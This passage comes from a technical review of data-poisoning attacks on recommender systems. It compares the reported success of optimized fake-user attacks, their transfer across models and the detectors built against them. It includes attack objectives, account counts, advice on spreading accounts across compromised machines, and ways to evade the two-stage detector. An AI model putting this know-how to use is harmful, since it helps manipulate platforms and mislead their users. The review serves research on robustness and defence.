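negative examples, whether the item is popular or not. On MovieLens-100K this is about $59q$. An obscure film with five real clicks and 47 fake ones therefore faces at least as many negatives as it has clicks, even though nine in ten of its clicks are fake. Under explicit-feedback MF, the same film would have only its five real ratings to set against the 47. This would explain why the poison model can get unpopular films onto only 2 percent of lists. It also makes the number of ratings per average item a natural yardstick for NCF, since it sets the number of negatives.

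*Dynamic Matrix Factorization with Priors on Unknown Values* (2015) gives a reason why the negatives carry information. It cites an experiment in which people mostly gave low ratings to randomly chosen songs, while the ratings they chose to give were spread almost evenly. Someone who has not rated an item would therefore probably like it less than the people who have. The paper adds a term to the MF objective that pulls predictions for unrated items towards a prior guess, weighted by a constant $\rho$. At $\rho=0$ the model ignores missing ratings, and at $\rho=1$ they count as much in total as the observed ratings.

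Sparsity looks like the larger factor, judging by two imperfect comparisons. On MovieLens-100K, random fillers gain 0.0094 against MF on star ratings and 0.0053 against NeuMF on clicks. These two tests use the same data but differ in loss, targets and number of fillers. Both gains are much smaller than the 0.59 on Instant Video.

The other comparison uses the same kind of loss on different data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2019) attacked NCF with 2 percent fake users on three datasets. They optimized the fake users against a neighbourhood recommender rather than NCF, and measured top-20 lists.

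| Dataset | Fake ratings per real rating | HR@20, random fillers | HR@20, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 0.3 | 0.0154 | 0.0247 |
| FilmTrust | 1.8 | 0.0312 | 0.2223 |
| Amazon video | 5.1 | 0.0652 | 0.3260 |

Training on clicks doesn't keep hit ratios low by itself. Using a list of 20 items raises them, but not enough to change this conclusion. When Huang and colleagues doubled the list from 10 to 20 for unpopular targets with 1 percent fake users, the poison model's hit ratios rose by a factor of about 2.2 to 2.3. Half of 0.3260 is still many times larger than any figure in their tables.

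The exact values may not be reliable, however. In the same table of Chen and colleagues, the attack with random filler items on MF trained by pairwise ranking on the Amazon data reaches 0.0874 with 1 percent fake users but only 0.0132 with 2 percent. A misplaced decimal point would explain the drop.

One could settle the question by training MF on Yelp twice with the same fake users, once on the observed ratings alone and once with the extra term for empty cells. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues ran this test.

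### What optimization adds

Even without optimization, every fake account gives the target item the top rating. The next table shows how much more each optimized attack raises the hit ratio than random fillers do. For the music data and Yelp, the comparison is with PGA instead of random fillers.

| Victim, data and targets | 0.3% fake | 0.5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MF, music, random | 83% | 38% | 30% | 12% | 5% |
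| MF, Yelp, random | 67% | 28% | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| NeuMF, Last.fm, random | | 43% | 45% | 24% | 12% |
| NeuMF, Last.fm, unpopular | | 67% | 52% | 40% | 27% |
| NeuMF, MovieLens-100K, random | | 67% | 57% | 63% | 58% |
| NeuMF, MovieLens-100K, unpopular | | 71% | 84% | 88% | 88% |
| NeuMF, MovieLens-1M, random | | | | | 37% |
| NeuMF, MovieLens-1M, unpopular | | | | | 60% |

The NeuMF figures at 0.5 percent rest on differences of less than one person, so they mean little. Elsewhere, optimization matters most when fake ratings are scarce relative to the real ratings they compete with, probably because almost any set of fillers works once fake users dominate the target's column. Its share falls as the number of fake users grows on the music data, Yelp and Last.fm. It stays high on MovieLens-100K, where even 5 percent fake users supply fewer ratings of the target than an average film already has.

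On Last.fm, with 5 percent fake users and random targets, 2.43 percent of real users saw the target item under the poison model's attack, compared with 2.16 percent under random fillers. The lead is about 12 percent, or two people out of 701. The standard deviations across the ten targets are 1.09 and 0.98 percentage points, so a gap of 0.27 points could easily be chance. Comparing the attacks target by target might show a steadier difference, but Huang and colleagues don't report that comparison.

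With unpopular target films on MovieLens-100K and 5 percent fake users, the poison model got the target recommended to 2.06 percent of real users, or about 19 people. The next best attack, PGA, reached 0.33 percent, or about three people. The gap is about five standard errors if the ten targets are treated as a sample, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. At 1 percent, the poison model's nine fake accounts reached 0.19 percent of real users, nearly as many as the 0.25 percent reached by 47 accounts with random filler items.

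PGA has no consistent advantage over random fillers against NeuMF. It does better on MovieLens-100K with 5 percent fake users, the same or slightly worse on Last.fm, and worse for random targets on MovieLens-1M. Huang and colleagues suggest that PGA does poorly because it targets a linear model. A simpler explanation is that PGA also picks its fillers at random, and their star values make no difference once the recommender turns every rating into a 1.

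Against MF, the S-attack gets the item seen by 5.1 times as many real users as PGA on the music data when 0.3 percent of users are fake, and by 1.06 times as many at 5 percent. On Yelp, the ratio falls from 2.9 to 1.06. The S-attack's lead in number of users is between 280 and 740 at every fraction on both datasets, and is largest at 0.5 percent on Yelp and 1 percent on the music data. The smaller leads are uncertain because there were ten targets and no reported standard deviations. The choice of real users to aim at also matters, since the S-attack did about as well as PGA when aimed at 400 random users.

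The S-attack's optimization lets an attacker get the same result with fewer fake accounts than PGA. Based on interpolation between PGA's results on the music data, an attacker would need about 74 PGA accounts to match 44 S-attack accounts, and about 160 to match 88. Across both datasets and fake-user fractions from 0.3 to 3 percent, PGA needs 16 to 81 percent more accounts than the S-attack.

Whether the extra accounts are a burden depends on how many machines they take. Fang, Yang and colleagues expect attackers to run fake accounts from compromised machines, with only a few on each to avoid IP address checks. They cite a finding that half of such machines maintain fewer than ten fake accounts in online social networks. At ten per machine, the 30 extra accounts on the music data take three more machines. An attacker who uses random fillers also needs no crawled ratings and no knowledge of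 the model. At the same rate, fake accounts equal to 5 percent of Yelp's users would take 58 machines, which looks like a lot. Researchers still use that fraction, and it is the default in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2025), for example.

The test in which fake users need not rate the target, described earlier, bears on how much the fillers do on their own. Huang and colleagues measured these hit ratios on MovieLens-100K with random targets:

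| Fake users | No attack | Random items | Bandwagon | PGA | Poison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0028 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 | 0.0034 |
| 3% | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0028 | 0.0027 | 0.0043 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 | 0.0025 | 0.0064 |

The simple rules could hardly have had any effect, because a fake user who picks 31 of 1,682 films at random has a 1.8 percent chance of picking the target. At 5 percent, the 47 fake accounts give it about one rating in total. Any effect that random fillers have under the usual rule therefore comes from rating the target.

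The poison model's 0.0064 is harder to interpret. The model that picks a fake user's items has just trained on data in which that user rated only the target, so the target is likely to be among the 31 items with the highest predicted scores. Many of the fake users may have rated it anyway, but Huang and colleagues don't report how many did. If most did, the drop from 0.0151 under the usual rule would mainly reflect the test's other change, no longer varying the fillers. If few did, fillers alone can promote an item, and a detector that looks for many top ratings on one item would miss the attack.

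## Do the results hold for other models, less data and later tests?

Most of the hit ratios so far come from attackers who had every rating and knew what kind of model the service would train. Real attackers usually have neither advantage. Other researchers have since run several of the attacks without these advantages and repeated the older attacks on new data.

### Seeing only part of the ratings

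Huang and colleagues gave the poison model 30 percent of the MovieLens-1M ratings instead of all of them. With 5 percent fake users, its HR@10 fell from 0.0099 to 0.0092, which means the target item reached the top 10 of about four fewer of the 6,040 users. The poison model still beat the bandwagon attack, which needs no ratings and reached 0.0080, but by a smaller margin.

This dataset is dense, so 30 percent of it still contains about 50 ratings per user. On Amazon Digital Music, 30 percent would leave three per user. A surrogate probably can't learn much about a person from three ratings, so the result may not hold on the sparse data where attacks on MF work best.

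Fang and colleagues' partial-knowledge attacker has to guess the vector length $d$ but sees the ratings closest to the target item. In the music data, the raters of an average item have together given about 60 ratings, so even a small subset can contain all the target's ratings and all its raters' other ratings. Those ratings largely determine how far fake ratings can move the target's vector. A wrong $d$ may also matter less than expected, because the S-attack uses its surrogate only to choose influential users and filler items.

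Zhang, Tian and colleagues tested a harder case in *Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (2021). Their attacker had 90 percent of the real clicks, with the rest missing at random, plus random false clicks equal to another 10 percent. A service might add such noise to protect its users' privacy. The researchers designed two attacks for this setting, RAPU-G and RAPU-R, both built on a weighted MF surrogate.

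RAPU-G is a bilevel attack like RevAdv, but it estimates which entries in the attacker's data are genuine. Every user and every item has two estimated ratios, one for how much of its data survived and one for how much of that is unaltered. For a single cell, let $K$ be the average of the user's and the item's first ratio, $\Gamma$ the average of their second, $\hat r$ the surrogate's prediction and $\bar r$ the average entry. The probability that an empty cell is a genuine non-click is then

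$$w=\frac{K\,\Gamma\,\phi(\hat r)}{K\left[\Gamma\,\phi(\hat r)+(1-\Gamma)\,\phi(\bar r)\right]+1-K},$$

where $\phi(z)$ is the density at 0 of a normal distribution with mean $z$ and standard deviation 0.3. The surrogate's training gives more weight to cells that are probably genuine. Both ratios start at 0.8. If $\bar r$ is 0.06, the share of filled cells on MovieLens-100K, an empty cell has a $w$ of 0.68 when the surrogate predicts 0 and 0.02 when it predicts 0.9. The surrogate therefore almost ignores an empty cell if the person would probably have clicked the item.

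RAPU-R avoids repeated training by working backwards from the change the attacker wants. To promote the target $t$ to user $u$, the attacker wants to shift $y_t$ in the direction of $x_u$. The attacker looks for a fake user's vector $x_v$ that satisfies $x_v^\top(y_t+x_u)=1$, and for fillers whose vectors satisfy $x_v^\top y=1$. The search covers only the most popular 10 percent of items, since missing data distort their vectors least. Each condition is a single equation in 64 unknowns, so many vectors satisfy it, and the published algorithm doesn't specify which one to use.

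The table shows HR@50 for five target items together, with weighted MF as the victim model. A hit means at least one of the five is on the user's top-50 list.

| Attack | MovieLens-100K, 0.5% fake | 5% | Amazon Instant Video, 0.5% fake | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0541 | 0.0541 | 0.0074 | 0.0074 |
| Random fillers | 0.0593 | 0.0682 | 0.0571 | 0.0998 |
| 10% popular fillers | 0.0600 | 0.0755 | 0.0554 | 0.0936 |
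| PGA | 0.0612 | 0.0737 | 0.0556 | 0.0993 |
| RevAdv | 0.0642 | 0.0856 | 0.0734 | 0.1488 |
| RAPU-R | 0.0734 | 0.0959 | 0.0770 | 0.1065 |
| RAPU-G | 0.0715 | 0.1116 | 0.0777 | 0.1709 |

RevAdv still beats random fillers when the data is imperfect, and RAPU-G beats RevAdv in all 24 combinations of dataset, victim and fake-user fraction that Zhang and colleagues tested. PGA does about as well as random fillers, as it did against NeuMF. RevAdv lost its lead over the simpler attacks when false clicks on MovieLens-100K reached 20 percent, but RAPU-G kept its advantage.

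It's less clear why RAPU-G does better. Its attack loss is a version of the S-attack's, with $b=0.1$, whereas RevAdv uses a softmax loss. RAPU-G also adds a term for each item's popularity before turning the fake users' scores into clicks, and it models the damaged data. There is no test of RAPU-G without that model, so any of these three changes could explain the gain.

RAPU-R is more than ten times faster than RevAdv and beats it in 11 of the 24 cases, mostly when there are few fake users. On Amazon Instant Video, its hit ratio falls from 0.1212 with 3 percent fake users to 0.1065 with 5 percent. This may be because RAPU-R gives every account the fillers with the highest estimated usefulness, so later accounts repeat earlier ones. Noise could also explain a drop of this size, since random fillers also do worse at 5 percent than at 3 percent against one victim on both datasets. The paper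 reports no standard deviations for these results.

### When the victim is a different model

Huang and colleagues also tested a victim model with a different number of network layers from the attacker's copy. The mismatch is small because both models still have the same two branches and the same loss. A harder case is one where the attacker computes fake users against one family of models and the service trains another.

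Three experiments allow a direct comparison of MF and NCF because each added the same fake users to both victims' data. The first is Tang and colleagues' test on Gowalla. In the second, Zhang and colleagues used only the part of NCF that multiplies the two vectors coordinate by coordinate, called generalized matrix factorization (GMF), and left out the network branch. The third comes from *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems*, whose attack, UNAttack, uses no latent vectors. The table gives the rise in hit ratio, in percentage points, with 1 percent fake users. The lists have 50 items in the RevAdv rows and 20 in the others.

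| Data | Attack | Model the fake users were built for | Gain on MF | Gain on NCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla, mean of four popularity groups | RevAdv | Weighted MF | 2.6 | 1.7 (NeuMF) |
| MovieLens-100K | RevAdv | Weighted MF | 1.8 | 5.4 (GMF) |
| Amazon Instant Video | RevAdv | Weighted MF | 8.4 | 8.0 (GMF) |
| FilmTrust | UNAttack | Neighbourhood | 22.5 | 20.3 |
| MovieLens-100K | UNAttack | Neighbourhood | 1.1 | 1.1 |
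| Amazon video, smaller sample | UNAttack | Neighbourhood | 36.2 | 28.9 |

RevAdv optimizes its fake users against weighted MF, but they usually work almost as well against the NCF model, NeuMF. The exception is Gowalla's most popular venues, where the attack gained only 0.8 points on NeuMF, compared with 3.9 on weighted MF.

Chen, Xu and colleagues conclude that NCF is more robust than MF trained by pairwise ranking, and credit the network's non-linearity. They compare relative increases in hit ratio. On the Amazon data with 2 percent fake users, UNAttack raised it 59-fold on NCF and 123-fold on MF. Much of that difference comes from the starting values. The hit ratio rose from 0.0055 to 0.326 on NCF and from 0.0033 to 0.408 on MF. On MovieLens-100K, both models ended at 0.0247. Also on MovieLens-100K, the same RevAdv accounts gained three times as much on GMF as on weighted MF. How vulnerable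 NCF is compared with MF seems to depend on the dataset, the loss and the version of NCF.

UNAttack's fake users transfer surprisingly well. They were designed for a neighbourhood recommender that uses each person's 30 most similar users. The attacker minimizes, for each real user $u$,

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_{v}\sigma(s_{uv}-s_{uf})+\lambda\sum_{i}\sigma(p_{ui}-p_{ut}),$$

where $s_{uf}$ is the similarity between $u$ and the fake user $f$, $v$ runs over $u$'s 30 current neighbours, $p_{ut}$ is the target's predicted preference, and $i$ runs over $u$'s top-20 list. The first sum pulls the fake user into the neighbourhood, and the second lifts the target into the list. The attacker then keeps the items with the highest values as fillers, as in the S-attack.

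With 2 percent fake users on FilmTrust, the attack reached 12.7 percent of users on the neighbourhood recommender it was built for, 25.7 percent on pairwise MF and 22.2 percent on NCF. The order was the same on the Amazon data. On the denser MovieLens-100K, the attack reached more users on the neighbourhood recommender (9.1 percent) than on the other two (2.5 percent each). This is probably because a fake user affects a neighbourhood recommender's predictions for a person only if it is among that person's 30 nearest neighbours, while in MF every rating of the target affects its vector. On dense data, the real ratings probably limit how far the fake ones can move that vector.

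On FilmTrust, UNAttack also does much better than random fillers, with a hit ratio of 0.2266 against 0.0071 for pairwise MF at 1 percent fake users. Huang and colleagues' poison model gained at most 88 percent more than random fillers against NeuMF. Part of UNAttack's larger lead may come from the baseline. Random, average and bandwagon fake users got identical hit ratios, to four decimals, against pairwise MF on FilmTrust at all three fractions. Different fillers should rarely give such close results, which suggests that the fillers had no effect there or that the results contain an error. Fake users transferred in all three experiments, but only this one supports the size of UNAttack's advantage.

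### Running the older attacks again

*Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, from April 2026, is the largest recent re-test of the older attacks on MF. It compares PGA, RevAdv, RAPU and DADA, among others, on three click datasets with 1 percent fake users. The attackers know the data but not the victim model, and compute all the gradient attacks below on a weighted MF surrogate. The table gives HR@20 in percent for five random targets, averaged over ten runs. The last column shows RevAdv combined with SharpAP, the paper's own method.

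| Data | MF victim | None | Random fillers | PGA | RevAdv | RAPU | DADA | RevAdv + SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | Weighted | 6.14 | 6.20 | 6.72 | 7.43 | 7.61 | 7.59 | 7.83 |
| MovieLens-1M | Pairwise | 2.94 | 2.96 | 2.98 | 3.33 | 3.07 | 3.44 | 4.34 |
| Gowalla | Weighted | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.42 |
| Gowalla | Pairwise | 1.45 | 1.47 | 1.56 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.73 | 1.89 |
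| Amazon books | Weighted | 0.162 | 0.163 | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 | 0.191 | 0.193 |
| Amazon books | Pairwise | 0.116 | 0.117 | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.129 | 0.134 | 0.140 |

RevAdv beats PGA and DADA beats RevAdv in every row, the same order that Tang and colleagues and Li, Di and Chen reported. The gaps are smaller than in the original work. Li, Di and Chen found that DADA more than doubled RevAdv's gain on weighted MF, but in the re-test DADA's gain is 12 percent larger on MovieLens-1M and about 40 percent larger on the other two datasets.

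RAPU beat RevAdv everywhere on damaged data, but in this test, where the attacker has the complete data, it leads only slightly on weighted MF and falls behind on pairwise MF for two of the three datasets. This makes sense if RAPU's advantage comes mainly from handling bad data.

How PGA compares with simple rules also varies from test to test. In this re-test it beats random fillers in every row, but by only 0.02 points on pairwise MF for MovieLens-1M. Zhang and colleagues found it ahead of random fillers in six of eight cases on weighted MF and in four of eight on GMF. PGA has no large, repeatable advantage over random fillers in any of these tests on clicks, as one would expect since it doesn't optimize its fillers.

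The absolute gains are very small. On MovieLens-1M with weighted MF, RevAdv's 60 fake accounts reach about 78 more people. On Gowalla, 131 accounts reach 21 more, while Tang and colleagues gained between 230 and 510 people with the same number of accounts on the same kind of victim model. Tang and colleagues used lists of 50 instead of 20 and didn't limit the length of the fake profiles. On Amazon books, 526 accounts reach only about 11 more of the 52,643 users.

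### Sparsity does not explain everything

The Amazon books result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks succeed when fake ratings of the target greatly outnumber the real ratings of an average item. That idea fits MF on star ratings but fits weighted MF much less well. The next table compares the five datasets on which researchers tested weighted MF with 1 percent fake users.

| Data | Items | Clicks per real user | Fake clicks on a target per real click on an average item | List length | Gain, random fillers (points) | Gain, RevAdv (points) |
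|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 1,682 | 106 | 0.16 | 50 | 0.63 | 1.78 |
| MovieLens-1M, five-star ratings only | 3,232 | 38 | 0.86 | 20 | 0.06 | 1.29 |
| Gowalla | 14,007 | 33 | 4.2 | 20 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Amazon Instant Video | 7,076 | 7 | 9.8 | 50 | 6.35 | 8.39 |
| Amazon books | 91,599 | 57 | 16 | 20 | 0.002 | 0.02 |

The books data have the highest ratio of fake to real clicks and the smallest gains. Weighted MF counts every empty cell, so the fake clicks are weighed against the empty cells of everyone who didn't click the target. If a click has a weight of 20 and an empty cell a weight of 1, as in Zhang and colleagues' settings, fake users equal to 1 percent of real ones supply one fifth as much weight as the empty cells, however few clicks the dataset's average item has. The attack's success then depends mostly on the score that the target has to beat.

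Instant Video is the only one of the five datasets where real users have few clicks. Weighted MF probably gives such users short vectors and low scores for most items, which would make it easy to get an item into their lists. The books data have eight times as many clicks per user, and thirteen times as many items for fewer than half as many places in the lists. This explanation is an inference from five datasets that differ in several ways at once, and no one has varied these factors separately. Sparse data make star-rating MF easier to attack, but they don't guarantee that an attack on weighted MF will work.

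### Unpopular targets

Several groups have found that attacks on MF trained on clicks gain fewer new viewers for unpopular items than for popular ones. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, RevAdv raised the HR@20 of targets among the most popular fifth of films on MovieLens-1M from 0.0871 to 0.1107 with weighted MF, or about 142 more people. For targets from the other four fifths, HR@20 rose from 0.0026 to 0.0049, or 14 more people. With pairwise MF, the gains were about 51 people for popular targets and seven for the rest. Tang and colleagues' gains on weighted MF also shrink steadily as targets become less popular.

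Zhang and colleagues split the MovieLens-100K films into five groups by popularity and attacked weighted MF with fake users that had 100 fillers each. The gain from RAPU-G was largest in the second most popular group, at 6.6 points, compared with 4.0 in the most popular group and 0.4 in the least popular. The very popular films had less room to gain because they were already on more than half of all users' lists. In the least popular group, RevAdv reached 0.15 percent of users, or about one person, and random fillers reached 0.29 percent, or about three.

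The exception is Huang and colleagues' poison model on MovieLens-100K. The same attack showed the usual pattern on their other two datasets, so the exception is probably specific to MovieLens-100K.

The re-tests also support a limit on profile length. On MovieLens-100K with weighted MF, Zhang and colleagues found that the older attacks weaken once each fake user has more than a certain number of fillers. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* later reported the same for its attacks. RAPU's hit ratio stayed stable as the number of fillers grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a dataset contains only a limited number of good fillers and that extra ones add noise.

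### Optimizing for a model the attacker hasn't seen

Transfer has a cost when the surrogate and the victim use different losses. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* reports that RevAdv, with a weighted MF surrogate and 1 percent fake users on MovieLens-1M, raised the HR@10 by 32 percent on weighted MF and by 16 percent on pairwise MF. SharpAP tries to reduce this loss by optimizing the fake users against the worst model close to the surrogate. The attacker's problem becomes

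$$\min_F\ \max_{\|\Delta\|\le\epsilon}\ L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^*(F)+\Delta\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\theta^*(F)=\arg\min_\theta L(\theta;\ \text{real clicks},\,F).$$

The inner minimization trains the surrogate on the real and fake clicks. The maximization then moves the trained parameters by the small step $\Delta$ that hurts the attack most, and the outer minimization improves the fake clicks against this altered model. The attacker doesn't need to solve the maximization exactly, because for a small radius $\epsilon$ the most harmful step follows the gradient of the attack loss, $\Delta=\epsilon\,\nabla L_{\text{adv}}/\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\|$.

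The paper justifies the method with a bound. If the victim's parameters $\theta^v$ are within $\epsilon$ of the surrogate's and the attack loss has a gradient that changes at a rate of at most $\ell$, then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^v)\le L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)+\epsilon\|\nabla L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*)\|+\tfrac{1}{2}\ell\epsilon^2 .$$

The bound is correct, but its assumption almost never holds. Two weighted MF models trained on the same data can be far apart just because one is a rotated version of the other. The experiments use $\epsilon=0.05$ for the whole parameter set, so a step spread evenly over the 9,246 user and item vectors on MovieLens-1M would move each by about 0.0005. An NCF model also has network weights that MF lacks, so the distance between the two isn't defined.

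The method may work for a simpler reason. Every real user's term in the attack loss contains the target items' vectors, so those vectors probably have the largest gradients and account for most of the step. The step then moves the targets slightly away from the real users, and the attacker has to compensate. If so, the method acts like the safety margin $\kappa$ in Huang and colleagues' loss.

In the experiments, SharpAP helps most when the victim differs from the surrogate. On pairwise MF, it multiplies RevAdv's gain by 3.6 on MovieLens-1M, 2.9 on Gowalla and 2.6 on Amazon books, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 on weighted MF. For pairwise MF on MovieLens-1M, that is about 84 new viewers instead of 23. SharpAP's hit ratios are 30 percent higher than RevAdv's on pairwise MF and 5 percent higher on weighted MF. The paper's headline improvements of 48 percent and 27 percent are relative to no attack.

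RevAdv with SharpAP has the same HR@20 values, 0.0783 on weighted MF and 0.0434 on pairwise MF, whether the surrogate is weighted MF or LightGCN, a graph-based model. Without SharpAP, RevAdv's results differ between the two surrogates, so one pair of values looks wrong and may be a copying error. Other results also support SharpAP's benefit on pairwise MF, because it gives similar improvements to DADA and RAPU and helps on the other two datasets. SharpAP has no test against NCF.

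### How few accounts are enough?

Mao and colleagues write that earlier attacks typically need fake users to exceed 1 percent of the user base, and claim that IndirectAD has a noticeable effect at 0.05 percent. The 1 percent figure is reasonable for models trained on clicks, where that many fake users often have little effect. It is too high for MF trained on star ratings, since the S-attack reached more than 5 percent of users with 0.3 percent fake users.

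The stated fractions also overstate the share of fake accounts in the victim's training data. Mao and colleagues calculate the number of fake accounts from the half of the users that the attacker uses to train the surrogate, but the victim trains on all users. On the books data, a stated fraction of 0.1 percent means ten fake accounts among 21,965 real users, or 0.046 percent.

The table gives HR@20 among targeted users, in percent, with weighted MF as the victim model. "Direct" is Tang and colleagues' attack, which promotes the target without a trigger item.

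| Data | Stated fraction | Fake accounts | None | Direct | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.1% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.14 |
| Books | 0.05% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Arts and crafts | 0.1% | 9 | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.73 |
| Arts and crafts | 0.05% | 4 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| Steam (games) | 0.1% | 15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Steam (games) | 0.05% | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
| MovieLens-1M | 0.1% | 3 | 5.36 | 5.57 | 6.51 |
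| MovieLens-1M | 0.05% | 1 | 5.82 | 5.36 | 6.20 |

IndirectAD has the highest hit ratio in every row, and at the larger fraction its lead is clear on all three sparse datasets. The evidence at the smaller fraction is weaker. On MovieLens-1M, the two results without an attack differ by 0.47 points, more than the 0.38 points IndirectAD gains with a single fake account. On the arts data, IndirectAD's gain shrinks from 0.72 points with nine accounts to 0.016 with four.

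Direct promotion also doesn't always fail as completely as it does in these rows. In one test on the books data with randomly chosen target users, it got no hits at either fraction. In another test that seems to use the same setting, it reached 0.31 percent of the targeted users with ten accounts and 0.15 percent with five, compared with 0.74 and 0.19 percent for IndirectAD. IndirectAD's lead with ten accounts is large compared with the standard deviations, but its lead with five is only 0.03 points, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.05. The trigger item therefore seems to help an attacker with about ten accounts on this dataset, but its benefit with five is uncertain.

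## Can the fake users be detected, or their effect reduced in training?

An operator who expects fake users can delete suspicious accounts before training, or train the recommender so that a few accounts have less effect. *Towards Adversarially Robust Recommendation from Adaptive Fraudster Detection* (2022) sorts existing defences into the same two groups. Researchers have tried both against optimized fake users, but in almost every test the attacker didn't account for the defence when computing the fake users.

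### What a rating pattern gives away

The older detectors reduce each account to a few numbers. Suppose user $u$ has rated the items in $I_u$, and item $i$ has $c_i$ ratings with mean $\bar r_i$. Two of the standard features are

$$\mathrm{RDMA}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\frac{|r_{ui}-\bar r_i|}{c_i},\qquad \mathrm{MeanVar}_u=\frac{1}{|I_u|}\sum_{i\in I_u}\left(r_{ui}-\bar r_i\right)^2 .$$

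RDMA is high for a user who disagrees with others about items that few people have rated. It has two variants: WDA leaves out the division by $|I_u|$, and WDMA divides by $c_i^2$ instead of $c_i$. MeanVar measures how widely a user's ratings scatter around the item averages. FMTD is the gap between the average of a user's top ratings and the average of their other ratings. TMF measures how much an account's top ratings fall on items that other suspicious accounts also favour.

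The S-attack's fake users are hard to detect with MeanVar because their filler ratings copy each item's mean and variance, so on average they vary as much as real ratings do. Only the five-star rating for the target, one of 21 ratings, is unusual. PGA's random fillers are easier to detect. Most items in a catalogue are obscure, so random fillers have small values of $c_i$, which raise RDMA.

A real user who rates generously tends to do so for most items. The S-attack draws each rating independently, so its fake users lack this consistency, and none of the six features captures the difference.

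### A classifier that has seen the attack

Fang and colleagues calculated the six features for every account. For each attack, they trained a separate support vector machine, a classifier that fits the boundary that best separates two groups, on 800 fake users produced by that attack and 800 randomly chosen real users. This test favors the defender because the classifier trains on more fake users than even the largest attacks in the paper contain (442 and 577 accounts).

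They then deleted every account the classifier flagged and trained the recommender on the rest. The last column below gives the estimated size of an S-attack that would reach the same number of people with no detector in place. These estimates are interpolated from the hit ratios without a detector.

| Dataset | Fake users | PGA, HR@10 after removal | S-attack, HR@10 after removal | Share of S-attack's hit ratio lost | Undefended S-attack of equal effect |
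|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.3% | 0.0028 | 0.0199 | 63% | 0.10% |
| Music | 0.5% | 0.0043 | 0.0342 | 78% | 0.19% |
| Music | 1% | 0.0311 | 0.1215 | 53% | 0.44% |
| Music | 3% | 0.2282 | 0.2994 | 28% | 1.5% |
| Music | 5% | 0.3243 | 0.3704 | 38% | 2.4% |
| Yelp | 0.3% | 0.0018 | 0.0242 | 62% | 0.11% |
| Yelp | 0.5% | 0.0062 | 0.0474 | 79% | 0.22% |
| Yelp | 1% | 0.1143 | 0.1831 | 59% | 0.45% |
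| Yelp | 3% | 0.3301 | 0.3968 | 27% | 0.90% |
| Yelp | 5% | 0.4081 | 0.4501 | 34% | 1.2% |

Detection hurts small attacks most. On Yelp with 0.5 percent fake users, the S-attack's hit ratio falls from 0.2262 to 0.0474, or from about 2,600 people to 550. With 5 percent it falls from 0.6813 to 0.4501, which still leaves 5,200 people. The last column suggests that this is because the detector reduces an S-attack of any size to the equivalent of one between a quarter and half as large. A small attack then loses most of its hits because each account matters a great deal, while a large one can lose accounts with less effect. An attacker can therefore counter this detector by registering more accounts. At 5 percent, even PGA, the attack that the classifier catches most easily, reaches 41 percent of Yelp's users.

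Much of the S-attack's advantage over PGA after the detector removes suspected fake users seems to come from its natural-looking ratings. On Yelp with an attack size of 0.5 percent, PGA, SGLD (which imitates real users) and the S-attack aimed at 400 random users all have hit ratios between 0.16 and 0.18 without a detector. After removal, the hit ratio is 0.0062 for PGA, 0.0278 for SGLD and 0.0265 for the S-attack. Aiming the S-attack at influential users instead of random ones raises its hit ratio after removal to 0.0474.

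The classifier also deletes real users. When there is no attack, removing the users it flags lowers the hit ratio of the ten target items by about a third, from 0.0017 to 0.0011 on the music data. Removing a few random users would hardly change the hit ratio, so the deleted users probably include people who had rated these obscure items. RDMA and its variants make such people look suspicious, so the defence also harms the sellers of obscure items.

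### A detector for the poison model

Huang and colleagues tested a two-stage detector on MovieLens-100K. The first stage is a support vector machine trained on 300 real and 300 fake users, using all the features above except TMF. The second stage counts the top ratings each film received from the accounts flagged by the first. It treats any film with more than four as a target and clears every flagged account that did not give a target the top rating.

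The detector works well on simple-rule attacks and PGA, missing under 6 percent of the fake users and deleting at most 0.5 percent of the real ones. The poison model's fake users are much harder to separate:

| Fake users | Accounts | Fake users missed | Real users deleted | HR@10 without a detector | HR@10 after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 38% | 12.7% | 0.0034 | 0.0030 |
| 1% | 9 | 34% | 12.7% | 0.0046 | 0.0029 |
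| 3% | 28 | 24% | 12.8% | 0.0100 | 0.0045 |
| 5% | 47 | 23% | 12.9% | 0.0151 | 0.0067 |

With 5 percent fake users, the attack gains about four real users after removal instead of twelve. But the operator also deletes about 120 of the 943 real users, a loss few services would accept, to catch 36 fake ones. With 0.5 percent fake users, it deletes about as many real users to catch three fake ones.

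The second stage should have cleared most of these real users, but it cleared few of them. The first stage flags 14 percent of real users, or about 133 people, and a popular film easily gets more than four top ratings from a group that size. The detector then mistakes popular films for targets and keeps nearly everyone flagged.

An attacker who knew about this detector could evade it more easily. Star values have no effect on Huang and colleagues' NeuMF, so a fake user could promote the target just as well by giving it three stars, and the second stage, which counts only top ratings, would miss that user. The attacker could also copy a real person's spread of stars for the fillers without weakening the attack. Huang and colleagues suggest other ways to evade detection, such as varying the fillers more or not always rating the target, but they tested none of these against the detector.

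Their Last.fm data contain no ratings, so these features are zero for every user. A service that trains on clicks needs a different detector.

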